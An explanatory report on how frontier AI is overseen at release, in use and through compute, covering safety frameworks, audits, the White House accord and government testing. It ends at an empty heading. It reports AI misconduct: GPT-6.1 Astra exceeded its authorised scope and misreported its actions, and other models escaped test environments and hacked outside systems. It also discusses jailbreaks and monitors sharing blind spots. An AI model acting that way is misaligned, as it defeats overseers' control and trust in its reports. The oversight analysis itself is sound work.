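# Oversight of frontier AI at release, in use, and through compute and model weights

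## Where frontier AI can be controlled, and by whom

Oversight of frontier AI means finding out what the most capable AI models can do, deciding who may use them, and stopping harmful uses. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. Training one takes so much money and hardware that a few companies do most of it, as Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) note in *Position*. Many more groups take part in oversight: the companies' own safety teams, outside auditors, government testing institutes, an American intelligence agency, regulators in Brussels and in the US states, firms that rent out computing power, and the officials who license chip exports. They can act when a model is released, while it is in use, and through the hardware and files it needs to run.

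### From the training cluster to the public

A model is trained in a data centre, where thousands of specialised chips spend weeks or months adjusting an enormous set of numbers called weights. The trained model consists of these weights, so anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run it without asking its developer. "Compute" usually means the chips and data centres that train and run models.

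The developer's own staff use a model first, often well before any outsider has access, and much of this use is real work, such as writing code or running experiments. A rule that applies only from the day of release doesn't cover this internal use. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the SAFE AI Act, a draft bill in the US Congress, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use as well as before release.

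Release means making the model available outside the company, usually in stages. Selected partners, such as a security firm or a power grid operator, may get access some weeks before the public. The public then gets access through an app or a programming interface that lets other companies build products on the model. The weights stay on servers that the developer owns or rents, and users send requests to those servers and get back answers.

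A session is one continuous stretch of use, from the first request to the last answer or action. It may be a two-minute chat, or an agent (a model equipped with software tools) working on a task for hours with nobody watching each step. A safeguard is any measure that prevents or limits harm during a session. Examples include training the model to refuse certain requests and using a classifier, which is a smaller model or added component that labels requests and answers as allowed or harmful.

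Some developers publish a model's weights. Anyone can then download and alter the model, and the developer cannot take it back.

### What an overseer can see and stop

Before release, testers can, for example, have the model try to break into a practice network, with its safeguards on or off, and compare their findings with the developer's own results. Whoever controls the release decision can withhold the model from everyone or limit it to a few partners. Restricting it is least disruptive at this stage because no customer has built anything on it yet. Testing takes days or weeks. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), provides for developers to voluntarily give the US government up to 30 days' access before other trusted partners get the model. Testers cannot observe how people will use the model after release.

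Once a model is in use on the developer's servers, the developer can see requests, answers and agents' actions as they happen, except where its privacy terms prevent this. It can react within seconds, for example by using a classifier to stop a harmful answer before it reaches the user, but it takes longer to spot someone who spreads a harmful project over many innocent-looking sessions. Outsiders see almost none of this unless they ask, and asking is slow. The EU AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. It gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Uuk (2026) notes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that in late November, three months later, the Commission was still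 asking OpenAI and Anthropic for further details of recent safety incidents, including how many there had been and where they had affected the EU.

Hardware gives a coarser view. A cloud provider, meaning a company that rents out computing power, knows who pays and how much computing they use, but often not what for. Goemans and colleagues go through three things such a provider could check, and find trouble with each:

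- **Who the customer is.** Critics have called identity checks by cloud providers incompatible with privacy rules.
- **What the customer is doing.** Software could scan a targeted part of the activity and keep logs only when it finds strong signs of misuse. For customers who run their own models on rented machines, this might need advances in confidential computing, which keeps data shielded even while a machine processes it.
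- **How much computing the customer uses.** A search for software flaws might show up as a spike, though perhaps not one large enough to stand out from ordinary heavy use.

The signals look more useful together. A content warning and a usage spike could jointly justify opening particular logs, unless the customer is a verified user with a legitimate reason for the work.

A provider that finds misuse can cut the customer off at once. Export controls on chips are slower because they block future shipments but leave chips already delivered running. Sellers may also lose track of where their chips end up. Hashim and colleagues report that in December 2026 members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips diverted to China through a company called Megaspeed, and that Huang told them he had been unaware of it. Stolen weights are the hardest to control because a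 thief who has copied them no longer needs the developer, so protection has to prevent the theft.

### Who holds which power

In the United States, much of the federal oversight before release is voluntary. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, examines models under agreements with their developers. It added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. External audits are also voluntary. Six companies have agreed with the Super Intelligence Force, the White House task force on AI, to hire auditors by 31 December 2026, but there is no deadline for the auditors to finish, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

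Binding duties come from California and the EU. California passed its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, in 2025. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) expect how the state carries it out to matter well beyond California. The EU has the widest formal powers over models, set out in the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*.

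| Body | Where it acts | Power it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | All three points | Delay or narrow a release, block answers, close accounts, withdraw a model, guard the weights |
| External auditors | Mainly release | Examine what the developer lets them see and report on it |
| CAISI | Release | Tests models by agreement with developers |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | Release | Its director decides which models pass a classified threshold of cyber ability; developers take part voluntarily |
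| UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) | Release and use | Tests models and helps improve safeguards, with developers' cooperation |
| EU AI Office | Release and use | Demands information and model access, requires fixes, fines up to 3% of worldwide turnover, requests withdrawal or recall |
| US states | Release and use | Pass and enforce their own laws, such as California's transparency duties |
| Cloud providers | Compute | Check customers, watch for unusual use, cut off service |
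| Export-control agencies | Compute | Refuse or restrict shipments of advanced chips abroad |

Oversight bodies need staff to exercise their formal powers. The EU unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the EU's enforcement powers began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). CAISI had no permanent leader in November and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), which carries the same Associated Press story, gives CAISI's new name as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, though the old abbreviation remains in common use.

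The US government has shown that it can stop a model, even though its oversight scheme is voluntary. The executive order expressly creates no licensing requirement, yet in the same month the administration made Anthropic suspend access to a model with advanced cyber abilities. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests that Congress consider this episode alongside the order. No statute sets a settled procedure for deciding when to stop a model, but three bills now before Congress would create one.

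### Why a check at release is not enough

Most rules and company policies so far focus on the model itself. A developer measures what the model can do, compares the result with a list of dangerous abilities, and chooses safeguards to match. Goemans and colleagues call this model-level governance. It depends on the developer finding the dangerous abilities before release, but a model's abilities can grow afterwards without any change to its weights. Goemans and colleagues divide this growth into three kinds.

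Inference gain is the improvement a model gets from using more computation on an answer, such as by reasoning for longer or making many attempts and keeping the best. Among the models of 2025, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small open-weight model, performed on par with OpenAI's larger o3-mini when researchers had it generate several solutions and repeatedly combine them. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Gemini 3, generally the stronger model, on a series of well-known benchmarks by producing between 1.5 and 2.5 times as much text. Someone planning harm could therefore jailbreak a leading model, which means finding an input that gets past its safeguards, and then spend more on computation than the testers did. Or they could take a weaker model whose weights are public and use extra computation to close part of the gap.

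Systems gain is the added capability that comes from the software around a model, such as search tools, a debugger, or instructions that split a job among several copies of the model. Google's Big Sleep combined a language model with a code browser and a debugger, and in 2024 it became the first such agent to discover a previously unknown software vulnerability. In autumn 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex system around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for a cyber espionage campaign. Building such a system takes skill but far less money than training a model, and once the method is known, it spreads freely.

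The third kind, asset gain, requires something the developer never had, such as classified data on software flaws or a government's weapons expertise. Earlier research cited in the paper found that specialised data sets could improve performance as much as a thousandfold increase in training compute would. Few actors hold such assets, so asset gain matters mainly for what governments themselves might do with a model. The paper also considers future models that keep learning during use, which would come to differ somewhat from the versions testers approved.

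Rules that select models by training compute have a related weakness. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that a developer can make a model more capable through extra computation during use while keeping it under a training threshold, and that this computation can cost as much as a small training run. The paper still finds such thresholds useful for an initial sorting of models, followed by monitoring and enforcement during use.

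One objection is that the underlying model still limits what these improvements can achieve. Big Sleep and most other striking demonstrations used models at or near the frontier, so the model remains the best place to intervene. Goemans and colleagues accept much of this, but answer that cheap improvements let more people reach a dangerous level of capability even if the highest level doesn't rise. Their answer is strongest for harms whose difficulty stays fixed, such as breaking into old software that nobody will update, and weaker where defenders get the better models first and use them to make attacks harder.

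Critics can also say that the alternatives are not ready, and the paper concedes much of this. Firms that build on frontier models are numerous and hard to supervise, licensing companies may protect incumbents, and nobody has yet examined in depth whether monitoring by cloud providers is feasible. Nine of the eleven authors also work at Google DeepMind, a developer that would benefit if other firms took on some of the responsibility. That is a reason for caution about who should carry the new duties, but it does little to weaken the diagnosis, which rests on examples from several companies. The authors also want the added controls to complement checks on models rather than replace them.

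### What several layers are worth

If no single check is enough, the natural response is to use several, an approach engineers call defence in depth. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) states that when the layers fail independently, the share of attacks that succeeds is the product of their miss rates.

Suppose a developer screens requests, screens answers, and reviews accounts for suspicious patterns, and suppose each of these layers misses 10% of harmful attempts. If the misses are independent, the share that gets past all three is

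0.10 × 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

Now suppose that 2% of attempts take a route that none of the layers watches. Perhaps the attacker is running a stolen copy of the weights on private machines. All of those attempts get through, along with 0.1% of the remaining 98%:

0.02 + (0.98 × 0.001) = 0.02098, or about 2.1%.

These figures are illustrative, not measurements. The result is about 21 times worse than the first one, and almost all of it comes from the unwatched route. A fourth layer of the same quality would only reduce the total to about 2.0%, while halving the traffic on the unwatched route would reduce it to 1.1% without a new layer. The average also understates the risk from an attacker who knows of the route, because they can take it every time.

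Layers can fail together even when every attempt passes through all of them. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) consider ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures were independent, all ten would fail together once in ten billion cases. In the extreme case where the techniques always fail together, the combined failure rate would be 10%, the same as for one technique alone. Dung and Mai also compared seven actual techniques and tentatively concluded that many of the weaknesses are shared. They mostly studied how developers train models, so the finding does not carry over directly to classifiers and auditors, but the question of what the layers have in common still applies.

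*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) warns that when AI models check other models, the checker may miss the same errors. It cites research across many pairs of models which found that their mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable, and that a model acting as judge favoured models similar to itself.

Safety claims about AI systems still rely entirely on evaluations that the companies produce or on assessors that the companies choose, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026). If a developer's tests miss a dangerous ability, an auditor who reads those tests and a regulator who reads the auditor's report will probably miss it too. Several civil society groups raised the same worry in an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises. They say the heaviest duties under the EU's rules depend on what companies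 declare about themselves, and they want the EU to be able to check those declarations, including figures for compute use and test results.

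## How developers decide on a release, and who audits them

The developer decides whether to release a finished model, to whom, and with what safeguards. Most leading developers have published rules for this decision, called safety frameworks, which link levels of dangerous capability to the safeguards a model needs. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, an AI governance research centre.

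### From test results to a release

The process starts with tests for dangerous capabilities. The developer picks harms that would be very large or hard to reverse, such as biological weapons or major cyberattacks, and testers try to get the model to do the dangerous work. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) mentions outside testers such as METR, which tests for dangerous capabilities in general, Apollo Research, which looks for deception, and Irregular, which assesses offensive cyber skills. Government institutes may test the same model at the same time.

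The developer then compares the results with the thresholds in its framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes how this step should work, drawing on industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The developer should first state how much risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity of harm. Nobody can measure that risk directly, so the developer should choose one measurable proxy for the danger and another for the strength of its safeguards, and link the two with an if-then rule.

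A hypothetical rule might be that if a model breaks into a realistic company network in more than 20% of attempts, its safeguards must stop at least 99% of requests for that kind of help. Both figures should include a margin of safety, because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly. If the company can't meet the safeguard requirement, it should pause development or withhold the model until it can.

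The required safeguards include security controls to prevent theft of the weights, and measures such as filters and monitoring to prevent misuse. Where these are not enough, the company needs positive evidence that the model is safe. It usually presents this as a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable. The argument may be that the model lacks the dangerous capability, that the controls would prevent harm even if it had that capability, or that the model is unlikely to try to cause harm. As Gomez and colleagues point out, developers have relied heavily on the first argument. It no longer holds once a model passes a higher threshold.

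A developer's staff write up the tests and safeguards for an internal review, and someone senior signs off on the release. The company usually publishes a system card at release, a document that reports the tests, known failings and safeguards. Outsiders generally see the card only once the decision is final, and the company chooses what goes into it.

### Thresholds, decision-makers and exceptions

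The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* set two thresholds, High and Critical, for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. A model rated High needed adequate safeguards before release, and one rated Critical also needed them during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the evidence and made a recommendation to the company's leadership, which made the decision. A board committee oversaw the process.

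The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* used "critical capability levels" for similar dangers and added harmful manipulation. Once a model reached one of these levels, the company had to prepare and review a safety case before a public launch.

OpenAI's framework also explicitly allowed the company to relax its own requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI had to say so publicly and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect from 8 July, has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. Stelling and colleagues found several companies measuring risk relative to competitors and warn that this could weaken standards collectively. Each company can point to another that has already relaxed its standards.

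Anthropic's policy has changed a lot from its original design. According to GovAI, the first version defined capability levels and the protections each would require. Version 3.0, which Anthropic (2026) announced on 24 February, relies much more on a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets goals for the company's safety work, and on Risk Reports. In version 3.4, notes on the old safety levels are in an appendix.

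Anthropic can change the roadmap's goals, though it says it will try not to lower one simply because it can't meet it. In April 2026 the company reported meeting two goals, by launching a set of ambitious research projects and completing an internal report on how different data-retention policies could improve its safeguards. Full-time staff, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board, receive the roadmap without redactions, so a fair number of people inside the company could notice if it fell behind on a goal. Anthropic says that since version 3.2, in late April, the Trust can also request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers.

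GovAI concluded that, on balance, honesty about constraints is better than commitments the company won't keep, but added that the result depends on how Anthropic implements the rewrite and how other companies react. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that Anthropic had broken promises many people had relied on when making important decisions, and saw flexibility as the new policy's basic design principle. Both views can be right, but a fixed threshold at least lets an outsider tell when the company has broken its rule, which is much harder with a goal the company may revise.

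### How the frameworks score

The most detailed comparison of the frameworks dates from December 2025, before Anthropic's rewrite. Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation SaferAI, scored 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria. They gave a score, quotations from the framework, their reasoning and a suggested improvement for each of the 780 pairs of company and criterion.

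Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere, which develops models for businesses, scored lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practice among the 12 for each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The study calls this score the "peer ceiling".

| Area | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
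| Treating risks with safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

The gap is widest in governance, even though companies could copy established practice from other industries. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%, and only Anthropic documented a similar position in detail. Seven of the 12 companies also scored 0% on internal audit.

Every company also scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many thresholds used words such as "severe" without a measurable condition. Most companies scored near zero on looking for dangers outside the familiar categories. Most frameworks used phrases like "may consider" for significant steps such as pausing development, and often didn't make clear who had the final say or a veto. A reader of such a framework can't predict what the company will do when a model crosses a threshold, or tell afterwards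 whether the company followed the framework.

The percentages reflect what companies had written down, which may differ from what they do, and the study checked whether a commitment was present more than how good it was. Its criteria come from earlier work led by Siméon Campos, who also co-wrote the study, and they apply the standards of much older industries to a young one. The peer ceiling partly answers this last concern because every practice in it already existed at an AI company. But the ceiling is 54%, which leaves nearly half of the criteria unmet by any company.

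California can now fine developers up to $1 million for violating their own frameworks, though Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains unclear. As a side effect, the law may give companies a reason to promise less.

### The model OpenAI held back

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra early that month and planned to follow it with GPT-6.1 Astra in October. The new model was expected to be much better at handling tasks without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

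Kanchwala reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations. One tested whether the model stayed within its authorised scope, and the other tested whether it reported its actions. If an agent exceeds its scope and also gives an inaccurate account of its work, the user may never find out.

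These tests measured how the model behaved rather than whether it had a dangerous ability, so a framework built only on capability thresholds could have allowed its release. Comparing the model with its predecessor can show that it has got worse, but doesn't show that the predecessor, which was already on sale, was safe enough.

The internal gate held in this case. OpenAI kept GPT-6.1 Astra back and released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

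OpenAI's record was less reassuring earlier in the year. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, recounts a New York Times report of 29 September that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Internal safety checks depend on management's willingness to act on them. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gave OpenAI credit for stopping GPT-6.1 Astra but argued that a private company should not be responsible for deciding whether its own potentially dangerous product reaches the public. No outsider appears to have had a say in that decision, and OpenAI would not have needed outside approval to release the model.

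### What an outside auditor needs to see

Outside testers usually examine one model, for a limited time, on terms negotiated by the developer. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose something closer to a financial audit. A third party would rigorously verify a developer's claims about safety and security, using deep and secure access to non-public information. The auditor would also compare the company's practices with its own policies, regulations and industry best practice.

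Public information isn't enough to audit a developer's release decision. A published test score rarely comes with the exact conditions of the test, and a reader can't tell whether the developer softened or withheld a bad result. When developers share more, they mostly do so under one-off contracts that the public never sees, and they can influence the timing, the scope and what gets published.

An auditor of the kind Brundage and colleagues describe might need access to the model's internals, its training records, figures on how the company allocates computing power, minutes of decisions and interviews with staff, depending on the question. For example, checking a claim that staff reviewed a model before using it internally takes records and interviews; testing the public product would not settle it. Companies have good reasons to keep much of this secret, so they suggest letting a few members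 of the audit team read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict non-disclosure agreement. An AI system could analyse material too sensitive even for that and pass on a summary.

Audits differ greatly in how much they establish. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves.

- **AAL-1** corresponds to the best of current practice. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can speak mainly about the properties of a particular system. The paper recommends it as a baseline for all frontier AI.
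- **AAL-2** gives the auditor more non-public information and requires less trust in the company's statements, so the auditor can reach conclusions about risks across the company as a whole. The paper sets it as a near-term goal for the developers closest to the frontier.
- **AAL-3** would have the auditor take still fewer assumptions for granted while examining the company's systems, processes and risks. It is not yet feasible, technically or organisationally.
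- **AAL-4** would let the auditor rule out deception by the company on any matter of real significance. It is not feasible yet either.

An auditor at AAL-1 can truthfully report that a model passed its tests even if the company gave misleading information about how it set them up. Only at AAL-4 could the auditor rule that out. Readers can easily miss this difference in a headline.

Audit findings can also go out of date within days if the developer changes the model, the software around it or the safeguards. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the assumptions behind each conclusion, and want the conclusion to lapse automatically when one of those assumptions stops holding. They propose periodic in-depth reviews of things that change slowly, such as governance, and an extra review whenever there is a new release or a serious incident.

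Paying for audits is a harder problem, because an auditor that a company picks and pays has a reason to keep that company happy. The paper's proposed remedies include disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts that stop companies shopping around for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and the companies they audit. It also calls for other ways of paying auditors, and for an oversight body that could take away their accreditation, modelled on the American board that supervises auditors of listed companies. Several of its authors work for organisations that would gain from more demand for audits, because they assess AI systems or insure against their failures. Their case for deep access doesn't depend on that interest, but the interest is a reason for someone else to set the standards.

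### Auditors inside the company

An internal audit team checks whether an organisation's controls work and reports directly to the board, so that the managers who run the controls don't also assess them. Listed companies, banks and public bodies routinely have one. Unlike an outside auditor, who visits from time to time, the team is always there and can, in principle, see everything.

Gomez and colleagues describe how a frontier developer could build such a team. They found little evidence that existing checks cover governance, organisation-wide controls, or whether a company follows its own safety framework. External checks also mostly leave out the risks of using a powerful model internally before release. The paper divides the possible work into three levels, which differ in cost and in how quickly the findings become outdated.

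| What the team audits | Examples | How fast findings go stale | Cost | Friction with releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Dangerous-capability tests, reliability of classifiers | Fast | High | High |
| The systems around it | Access controls, logging, protection of weights, incident response | Moderately fast | Medium | Medium |
| Governance | Who may approve a release or override a control, how warnings reach the board | Slowly | Low | Low |

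Model audits assess dangerous abilities most directly, but they need scarce specialists and can delay a launch. They also don't test whether a thief could copy the weights. Governance audits take fewer resources, and they address failures like the one the New York Times reported at OpenAI, where the question is what happened to a warning after someone raised it. Gomez and colleagues consider a combination of all three levels of audit the most resilient, since one level can make up for a failure at another.

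Audits are hard to time whichever level a company chooses. The paper cites an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days, so a team that audits once a year would see about three releases between reports. It suggests combining regular reviews with rapid ones and some continuous checks. For staffing, the paper favours having a chief audit executive inside the company bring in outside specialists. The most sensitive information can then stay with a few insiders, while the outsiders add credibility.

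Internal auditors' independence remains the weak point because they are employees. In earlier work that the paper discusses, Schuett doubts how independent they can be in a fast-moving company still led by its founders. Reporting directly to the board helps only if the board is willing to act on bad news.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, six companies promised to adopt both kinds of audit when their executives and President Donald Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration now uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Some accounts name SpaceX instead of xAI because SpaceX owns xAI. Microsoft and Amazon are not on the list.

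The signatories committed themselves to four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave, during training and in use. These cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and the companies should also make sure that models don't hack into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
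3. An independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

The wording about hacking reflects recent cases, disclosed by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, in which their models got out of test environments or into other organisations' systems.

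The accord set no dates, but these followed on 3 December, after a meeting between the companies and the White House's Super Intelligence Force (SI Force). According to Stan, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards for those controls in place and aim to hold a board committee meeting.

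Trump announced the SI Force on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it, and its vice chairs are Emil Michael, an undersecretary of defence, Scott Kupor, and Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that it adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day window for working out how the government should handle AI. That window closes in mid-February 2027. Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, run the SI Force's working group on the accord, while Michael is building a system for companies to report incidents. The SI Force also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on three areas of risk. Gold (2026) lists these in *White House's AI task force gets to work* as the security of computer systems and vital infrastructure;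 biological threats and other technology with both peaceful and harmful uses; and developers' control of and responsibility for their models.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the administration announced no means of enforcing it, according to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. A company that misses a deadline faces embarrassment and perhaps anger from the White House. The accord also sets no date by which the auditors have to finish.

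Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord also leaves open who is qualified to audit, what independence requires and how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a company's controls and then assess them, or agree to a scope so narrow that it excludes the main risks, and the company could still say it had kept its promise. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assurance and so has an interest in stricter rules about who may provide it, but the criticism is correct. A company could satisfy the accord with an audit at the level Brundage and colleagues call AAL-1, or with something weaker.

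Supporters of self-regulation point first to the difficulty of the subject. Trump argued that outsiders would struggle to examine such complex models, and that the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA can deal with people who misuse them. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, said that technical progress had made the proposals in an earlier congressional report on AI obsolete, which suggests that detailed rules could become outdated just as quickly. Nvidia's Jensen Huang sees no conflict between safety and innovation. Voluntary commitments are also faster than legislation. The companies agreed on dates within about two months of signing, while Congress has not yet passed any of the bills before it, some of which would require outside checks.

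Complexity is at least as strong an argument for auditors with expertise and deep access as it is for leaving companies alone. The agencies Trump named can pursue criminals who misuse a model, but this does not fill the gap in oversight, because the accord followed incidents in which models caused trouble during their developers' own tests. Alex Pascal, executive director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which researches internet policy, argued that only robust legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the harms.

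Two signatories, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, also called the accord a start, and its text allows that laws or regulations may eventually make sense. David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, sounded more satisfied, saying the companies were "accepting responsibility", according to Basu.

The board committees may give an early sign of how much difference the accord makes. If they meet by the end of January as planned, an auditor hired in late December will have had about a month to work, and the directors may have little to read except reports by the company's own staff.

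## Government testing before release

The White House accord lets each developer choose and pay its own auditor. Government testers aren't paid by the developer, and they can draw on secret knowledge about cyberattacks and weapons. In the United States and Britain, though, they can normally test an unreleased model only if its developer agrees.

### What the executive order provides

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Much of it concerns the defence of government networks and essential services against hackers who use AI. Section 3 covers the release of new models. According to the text in the Federal Register, the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had 60 days to set up a process with these steps:

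1. The agencies build a classified benchmark, a set of secret tests of how well a model can carry out cyberattacks, and a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer that wants to take part asks the government whether a model still in development passes the threshold. The NSA's director decides, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others.
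3. If the model passes, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before sharing it with "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

The 30-day period ends at the release to partners, which may come weeks before the public release. Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer that offered the government five days would still comply with the order.

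The last clause of the section prohibits using the section to create a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new models. The order has no provision for what happens if testers find something alarming. It contains no power to delay a release and no procedure for settling a dispute. It also creates no rights that a court could enforce, so a developer that thinks the NSA has misjudged its model cannot sue under the order.

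The Congressional Research Service warned in July that the scheme could miss dangerous models if a major developer declined to take part, the criteria were too narrow or the review was too short. It also pointed out that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems gives hackers a new target.

### The unpublished framework

A White House official told reporters that the agencies had finished the framework by their deadline at the start of August and were discussing next steps (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). The White House did not release the document, the measures the tests use, or the date when companies would start using the framework (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). It also would not say who had seen the document (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI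 framework is done*).

The framework was still secret on 10 September, when CBS News reported on it. The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, had sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration that month. The Office of the National Cyber Director later refused to produce key documents anyway, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

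Outsiders therefore know what the order told the agencies to build, but they don't know what result makes a model "covered", how many models have reached it, or what the government asks of a covered model's developer.

### Is approval now required in practice?

Some observers doubted from the start that participation would be truly voluntary, and *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) listed this among the open questions in late July. They had some reason for doubt, since the administration had already stopped an Anthropic model in June. In September, a senior US official described having American agencies test models first as "our policy with every new frontier model", according to Politico reporting cited in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026).

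OpenAI, however, attributed the delays on public record to its own safety framework and tests. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out that its coming GPT-6 Astra model had reached the framework's Critical cyber threshold. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it promised to work with government agencies to test the model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, confirmed the Critical rating and disclosed that the company had delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks to strengthen its safeguards. OpenAI mentioned no government request for the delay. Later that month it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, again citing its own tests.

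In September, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give UK AISI early access to OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and Luna and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The request is the clearest sign of government influence on a launch since August. All three models came out on 22 September, and nothing suggests that the request changed that date.

A review by American agencies now appears to be a normal step before a major launch, but the evidence does not show that developers need approval. Good evidence of that would be a case where a developer was ready to launch, the government objected and the developer waited. No such case appears to have become public since August, though one could easily have stayed hidden because the framework is secret and the talks are confidential.

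### The two institutes and the dispute over early access

Two civilian bodies were already testing models when the order gave the NSA its role. In the United States, agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), access to major new models before and after public release. The Congressional Research Service notes that these agreements did not provide for publishing the results.

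The executive order doesn't mention CAISI and includes NIST only among the bodies that the lead agencies must consult. CAISI no longer publishes its research, so the American public now learns little from the civilian testers or from the NSA.

UK AISI is a research organisation within Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It has tested frontier models since November 2023 in several fields that matter for national security and public safety, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. It depends on developers' cooperation but publishes many of its findings, including ones that are awkward for the developers.

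The September request, which came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, showed how fragile that cooperation is. Politico's sources said US officials wanted to review the models before foreign partners saw them. Kelly notes that this was also the second time within a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to UK AISI.

In October the administration reversed its position and again let developers share models with UK AISI before release, according to a Telegraph report that Reuters summarised in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

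The American government may have good reasons to test a model first, for example if the model can break into government systems. But there are only a few weeks for testing before a launch, and testers who have to wait may not get access in time. By 10 November, UK AISI was again testing an unreleased OpenAI model.

### What one test delivered

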